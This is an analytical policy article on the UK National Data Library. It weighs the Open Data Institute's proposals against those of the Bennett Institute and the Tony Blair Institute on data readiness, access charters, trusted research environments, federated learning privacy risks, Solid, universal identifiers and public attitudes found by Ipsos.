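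The ODI found that agents turned from official data to news articles or commercial databases. Its *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library*, which introduces the full report, says that agents do this "often", but neither that summary nor Simperl's article gives a count, names the agents or lists the tasks. The cause is also uncertain. The official data may have been unusable, the prototype's search may have returned the wrong files, or the agents may have searched the web by default. The ODI blames the data, and the crime example supports this, but agents that search the web by default would continue to do so even if every department improved its files.

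The findings also partly conflict with the ODI's earlier statements. Its January 2025 white paper described UK open data as "of high quality", but in March 2026 Simperl told Horton that much of the data the library would rely on "is not yet usable by modern AI systems". The difference is partly one of emphasis. The white paper also said that datasets were hard to find, access and combine, and the ODI was already criticising the state of government datasets in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Figures can also be accurate but stored in a file that software cannot interpret. But a table that stops in 2018 is not high-quality data for most present purposes, and "fairly well-structured" is hard to reconcile with Simperl's account of misleading titles and inconsistent date formats. The 2026 judgement deserves more weight because the ODI had by then processed the files.

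The ODI concluded that starting is not difficult and that the government should improve public datasets before making them accessible through the library. Its own experience counts against that order, because it found the stale Home Office table and the incompatible council releases within months by putting imperfect data into a working system. Central software can also do some of the repair, such as converting formats, but it cannot determine which of two tables a department regards as current, so the publisher has to resolve that. The government's clean-up of broken links on data.gov.uk does not solve this problem either, since a working link can still lead to a vague or outdated table.

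### The Bennett Institute's alternative

Goldacre and his Bennett Institute colleagues Seb Bacon and Pete Stokes answered the same call for white papers with a plan for small, replaceable services connected by a central hub. Under their rule of "take only what you need", expert teams would prepare data where it is already held, and only the minimum needed for each analysis would move. A researcher studying school results and family income, for instance, might receive one prepared table without access to the full tax and education records.

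The Times Higher Education's *Goldacre warns Labour against ‘monolithic’ national data library* quotes the submission's argument that a single huge database would be "terrible for privacy" and bad for audit and data management. A team that has spent years building a national dataset will also resist handing it over, for fear that outsiders will misunderstand it and publish misleading results.

The privacy objection has little force against NDL-Lite, because anyone may copy open data. The point about data management does apply, because once a file leaves the people who understand it, its new holders may not know that a definition changed halfway through. However, small services work together only if they share standards, and the ODI has much more to offer on standards. The two plans are largely compatible, because DCAT and Croissant could connect the Bennett Institute's components.

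The ODI and the Bennett Institute differ more on how to begin. The ODI's white paper describes a broad set of functions, including some that nobody knows how to build well. The Bennett Institute would begin with small wins and automate later, and it wants any failures to be quick and informative. It also argues that its approach, unlike the big central systems, "hasn't failed". This argument is weak because nobody had yet tried the plan across government, but testing quickly is a good idea.

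NDL-Lite would also benefit from having its parts tested separately, because its pipeline, search and agents are separate pieces of software. The ODI could give an agent the correct crime table and see whether the agent uses it. If it does, the search was at fault. If it still goes to a news site, the ODI could tidy the table, try again and count how often the agent's behaviour changes.

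## Safeguards: who may use the data and who decides

Anyone may copy the open data in NDL-Lite, but much of the government's data is about people. In its August 2024 evidence, the Open Data Institute told the government that the "richest and most valuable data" in the public sector relates to individuals, and that the public has little trust in how organisations handle it. The institute gave no figures for either claim.

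Survey evidence supports the claim about trust. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2025), which DSIT commissioned, cites a 2020 survey in which 35% of working-age adults supported data sharing between departments if it improved services, while 39% opposed it whatever the benefit. The claim about value is harder to establish. AlphaFold, for example, relied on data about proteins, but many questions about public services, such as why people leave work through ill health, need records about individuals.

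### One request, from charter to review

The Open Data Institute's white paper of January 2025 proposes a charter that would set a minimum standard for every dataset and every researcher. Members of the public, researchers and innovators would write the charter together and update it regularly. For example, a researcher might request hospital eye scans and employment records to train an AI model that predicts which people with diabetes will lose their jobs because of failing sight. Her request would have to meet the charter's standard.

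The ODI's model was the Data Charter of Camden, a London borough. Involve, which ran the process, records that 19 residents met on three Saturdays in autumn 2021, questioned experts and agreed on the charter's principles. Camden Council's *Camden updates Data Charter* (2023) describes a second panel of about 20 residents. The eight principles in the council's *Data Charter* are broad. One is that data should serve the public good, which a researcher and a drug company that wanted the same scans could both easily promise.

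Camden has also reduced the role of its panels. The council at first promised to hold one every year to check that its projects met the charter, according to UKAuthority's *Camden Council adopts data charter*. In *Our commitments to the Data Charter*, the council said it would move to less formal neighbourhood events by May 2024, and it now promises a panel only for technologies or uses of data that are new to it. The events may reach more people, but a panel that spends a day questioning experts can examine a project much more closely. The ODI recommended the Camden model eight months after the May 2024 deadline without mentioning the change.

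The eye scans would then face stricter checks. The ODI's example is INSIGHT, a research hub for eye data that the ODI had worked on. Patients, members of the public and medical experts sit on INSIGHT's data access board, which only advises on requests. A patient might ask whether employers could get hold of the predictions, which an engineer might not think of. The ODI does not specify who would make the final decision. It expects many publishers to keep their existing processes, so the researcher could still have to wait for separate approvals for the scans and the employment records.

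If both requests succeed, she works inside a trusted research environment (TRE) such as OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing NHS records, and staff normally check her results before she takes them away. Checking a table is fairly simple, because staff can remove any figure that describes only two or three people. A trained AI model is much harder to check, because it may have retained details of individual patients that nobody can find by reading through its millions of numbers. The white paper does not address this problem, which is a serious gap in a plan for an AI-ready library.

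The ODI wants reviews to continue after a project begins. A panel at OpenSAFELY examines data use every quarter and can change the policy for researchers in response to misuse. Such reviews should make later projects safer, but they cannot recover leaked data.

### Rules that software can read

The ODI wanted software to do some of the checking. The Data Privacy Vocabulary provides standard terms for recording who controls personal data, what the data are, what the controller does with them and why. In the ODI's example, a company called Acme collects and uses email addresses to provide a service. The Open Digital Rights Language provides standard terms for permissions, such as a rule that people may copy a file but not alter it.

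For the eye scans, the entries might name the hospital as controller, allow medical research only and prohibit copying outside the TRE. If an insurer gave "pricing" as its purpose, software could reject the request immediately, leaving the board more time for difficult cases. A researcher could also search for every dataset that permits medical research, which is slow when each publisher explains its conditions in a separate document.

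The labels alone cannot ensure that users follow the rules. The insurer could enter "medical research" as its purpose, and somebody would have to check whether that was true. A TRE can enforce a ban on copying by blocking the command, but a label on a downloaded file only states the ban. The ODI accepts that these vocabularies would only partly automate compliance checks. Yet its list of tools ends with "Croissant for ensuring data is used for the benefit of all", although a metadata format cannot ensure this.

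### Training a model without moving the records

The ODI proposed federated learning for data that cannot leave the organisations that hold them. A central server sends the same model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns the adjusted weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server merges them, usually by taking an average that gives larger hospitals more influence. If hospital k has n_k of the n patients and returns weights w_k, the merged weights are the sum of (n_k/n) × w_k over all the hospitals. The server then sends out the merged model for another round, repeating the process until the model stops improving.

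According to the white paper, this allows training on private datasets "without compromising their privacy and access policies". The records do stay where they are, but the updates can reveal what is in them. Imagine a very simple model that predicts how many months a patient will remain in work:

prediction = (u × age) + (v × sight score) + c

Training adjusts u, v and c. If a hospital trains on one patient and the prediction is too high by e, the standard method changes the three numbers in proportion to e × age, e × sight score and e. For a patient aged 54 with a sight score of 7 and an error of 2, these are 108, 14 and 2. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two by the third to recover the patient's age and sight score exactly. Real updates combine many patients, which makes this much harder, but they also contain far more numbers that an attacker can use.

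The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns of several such attacks. Its *Federated learning* lists membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the data has diabetes, knowing that a person's record is included reveals their diagnosis. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, on the website of Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cautions against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a British government post written with the American standards institute NIST, described research on such attacks a year before the white paper.

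The ODI had reached a similar conclusion. In *Federated learning*, a report for the ODI, Shteyn, Kollnig and Inverarity (2023) rated the technique's potential for confidentiality as "Low" and for security as "Very low". They found that organisations more often adopted it to train on more data, save resources or improve their models. The white paper's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement, and the ODI should have avoided it, given its own research.

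Other techniques can reduce the leakage. With secure aggregation, the server can read only the hospitals' combined update. Differential privacy adds random noise so that any one patient's data makes little difference to the result. The noise can make the model less accurate, and Shteyn and colleagues note that badly chosen settings may still expose data. The white paper would have been right to recommend federated learning with these protections.

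Even then, the basic method would not give the researcher what she needs. It suits hospitals that hold the same kind of scan for different patients. Her scans and employment records cover the same people but are held by different organisations, so somebody still has to match each person's scans to their employment records.

The ODI also suggested synthetic data, artificial records that an AI model generates to resemble real ones. The researcher could use them to write and test her software while she waits for approval, but she would need the real records for her final results because the artificial ones may miss the patterns she is looking for. Making synthetic records more realistic increases the risk to privacy. If only one young man in a small town has a rare eye disease, a very realistic dataset may include somebody recognisably like him. Leaving him out would be safer, but the researcher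 then couldn't learn anything about the disease from the data.

### Solid and the records the state must keep

The ODI also proposed Solid, a standard for personal data stores of which it is the custodian. It told the government that several pilots already used Solid, but gave no results from them. It said the technology would give the library "a cutting edge" over earlier public sector projects.

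Solid suits some kinds of public data better than others. A person could sensibly keep a copy of her school certificates or medical history and let an employer or an app read it. But a taxpayer cannot withdraw the tax authority's access to his earnings data, and a court cannot let a defendant delete a conviction. The state has to keep its own authoritative copy of these records, whatever the person stores elsewhere. Solid could still let people see their records and permit additional uses, such as research. This would be useful, but it would give people much less control over their personal data than Solid's supporters usually promise.

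Requiring individual permission can also skew research data. If people who distrust the government refuse more often than others, the remaining data will describe the population less accurately. A model trained on that data might then work worst for the patients who were most reluctant to take part.

### The disagreement with the Tony Blair Institute

In February 2025, *Governing in the Age of AI* (Johnson and Refsum, 2025), written for the Tony Blair Institute and The Entrepreneurs Network, set out a five-year plan for the library. The ODI replied that month in *National Data Library*, agreeing that departments should keep their own data, that the government should build the library in phases, and that a public register should list approved projects and the data they use.

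The sharpest disagreement was over a universal personal identifier, a single number for each person across all public services. Johnson and Refsum pointed out that the NHS number and the National Insurance number belong to separate systems, so officials sometimes have to match people by name and address. They thought this was too unreliable for services that deal with a named individual. The ODI objected that a universal number could create a central point of weakness and give too much power to whoever controls it. It preferred "more contextual, privacy-preserving approaches" but did not describe any.

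One person told Ipsos that their benefits stopped after the tax authority wrongly identified them as employed, when they were unable to work. If officials had confused two people, a reliable universal number might have prevented the error. But the error also did more damage because one office acted on another's data. For research, the government could avoid a universal number by having a linkage service give each person a different code in every project. A researcher could then join scans to employment records but couldn't link the resulting file to another researcher's. Public services would still need to know who each person is, and the ODI has no clear solution for them.

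The two sides are closer on charging for access. Johnson and Refsum wanted to recover costs rather than make a profit, with large companies paying the most, discounts for universities and small organisations, and free access to open data. The ODI accepted that there was a case for charging industry but worried that fees would create new inequalities. The proposed discounts would address much of that concern. Ministers have not settled the question. Murray told O'Malley in June 2026 that the data could have "a monetisation value" but that the government had no rule yet for deciding which data to sell.

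The ODI thought six months was too short for the first phase and suggested 12. It warned against rushing and wanted longer consultation. The government then took more than 15 months after the report to launch a catalogue of open data, which supports the ODI's doubts. However, the ODI was less cautious than Johnson and Refsum about health data. It wanted TREs with NHS records among the library's first collections, whereas they expected to leave health data out of the first phase because the law on confidentiality was so complicated.

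The ODI also argued that a public register was not enough without "meaningful participation". This made Johnson and Refsum's plan sound narrower than it was. They had recommended that citizens help design the privacy rules, access rules and commercial model, with dedicated funding and special efforts to reach underrepresented groups.

The ODI differs from Johnson and Refsum mainly over individual requests. Johnson and Refsum wanted to replace the separate departmental committees with one Data Access Committee, under a senior official from the UK Statistics Authority. Within two years it would process every request in two weeks, and researchers with a good record could reuse their permissions. They argued that duplicate committees cause delay and that demand for data rises when approval is quicker. They did not propose seats on this committee for patients or other members of the public, where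 the ODI would want them.

A single committee would help a researcher waiting in two queues, but a board of patients that meets once a month could not keep to a two-week limit. The library could let officials approve routine requests quickly and send new kinds of use to a board with public members. Johnson and Refsum already wanted the committee to sort requests by risk, and Camden now reserves its panels for new technologies and uses.

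### What people told Ipsos

Ipsos spoke to 79 people across the UK in February and March 2025, through ten online focus groups and ten telephone interviews with people who use little digital technology. The government published the findings only in April 2026, less than two months before the launch. The research was qualitative, so it cannot show how common each opinion is, and participants were reacting to an unfinished proposal.

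Many participants first imagined a central store of everyone's data, partly because of the word "library". They were reassured to hear that departments would keep their own data, though some soon went back to imagining a central store. They also found trusted research environments (TREs) reassuring but worried that someone working from home could take screenshots. Ipsos notes that a TRE would not allow this. But a TRE could not stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone, so the worry is reasonable wherever researchers can see individual records.

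Participants were much more comfortable with access for public bodies than for private companies, which they expected to put profit first. They were tentatively open to universities and charities. When presented with a hypothetical case in which technology companies were given education data to build AI marking tools, they worried about teachers' jobs and about poorer schools missing out. This wariness of companies is awkward for the ODI, which wants start-ups to benefit from public data. It matters little for open data about traffic or the weather, but for personal data the ODI would have to persuade people that a company's project serves the public. A charter that innovators helped to write might not be the best way to do that.

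Ipsos's research partly supports the ODI's case for public participation. People wanted to know who would use the data and why, and they also wanted public oversight. Ipsos found that transparency alone "did not reduce overall distrust" of the government's ability to manage the library responsibly. It did not test whether public panels would increase trust, so the ODI's remedy is plausible but unproven.

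Many participants also wanted to be able to opt in or out of sharing their own data. The ODI's charter and access boards do not include this option. A patient on a board could vote to let a company use the eye scans, and another patient who objected could not withdraw hers. Johnson and Refsum included opt-in and opt-out arrangements in their proposed legislation, so the institute's proposal came closer than the ODI's white paper to what participants wanted on this point.

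### What the launched library has tried

None of these safeguards has yet been tested in the National Data Library. *Faster support for children to get school ready* says the library opened with "only non-personal, aggregated data", which needs neither an access board nor a TRE. O'Malley found no plans in the library's roadmap for sharing personal data across public services. INSIGHT and OpenSAFELY show that some of the safeguards can work elsewhere, but each deals mainly with health data and has its own specialist staff. A national library would also have to apply them to tax, school and benefit records.

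At the launch, the government also announced a separate early years project, which may be the first real test of safeguards. Health visitors, teachers and childcare providers would share detailed records about individual children, and the government thinks the project could later contribute to a collection in the library. It has asked parents about their experience of getting support and where better data sharing would have helped. In the announcement, the government promises "robust safeguards" but states no role for parents in deciding who may see their children's records.
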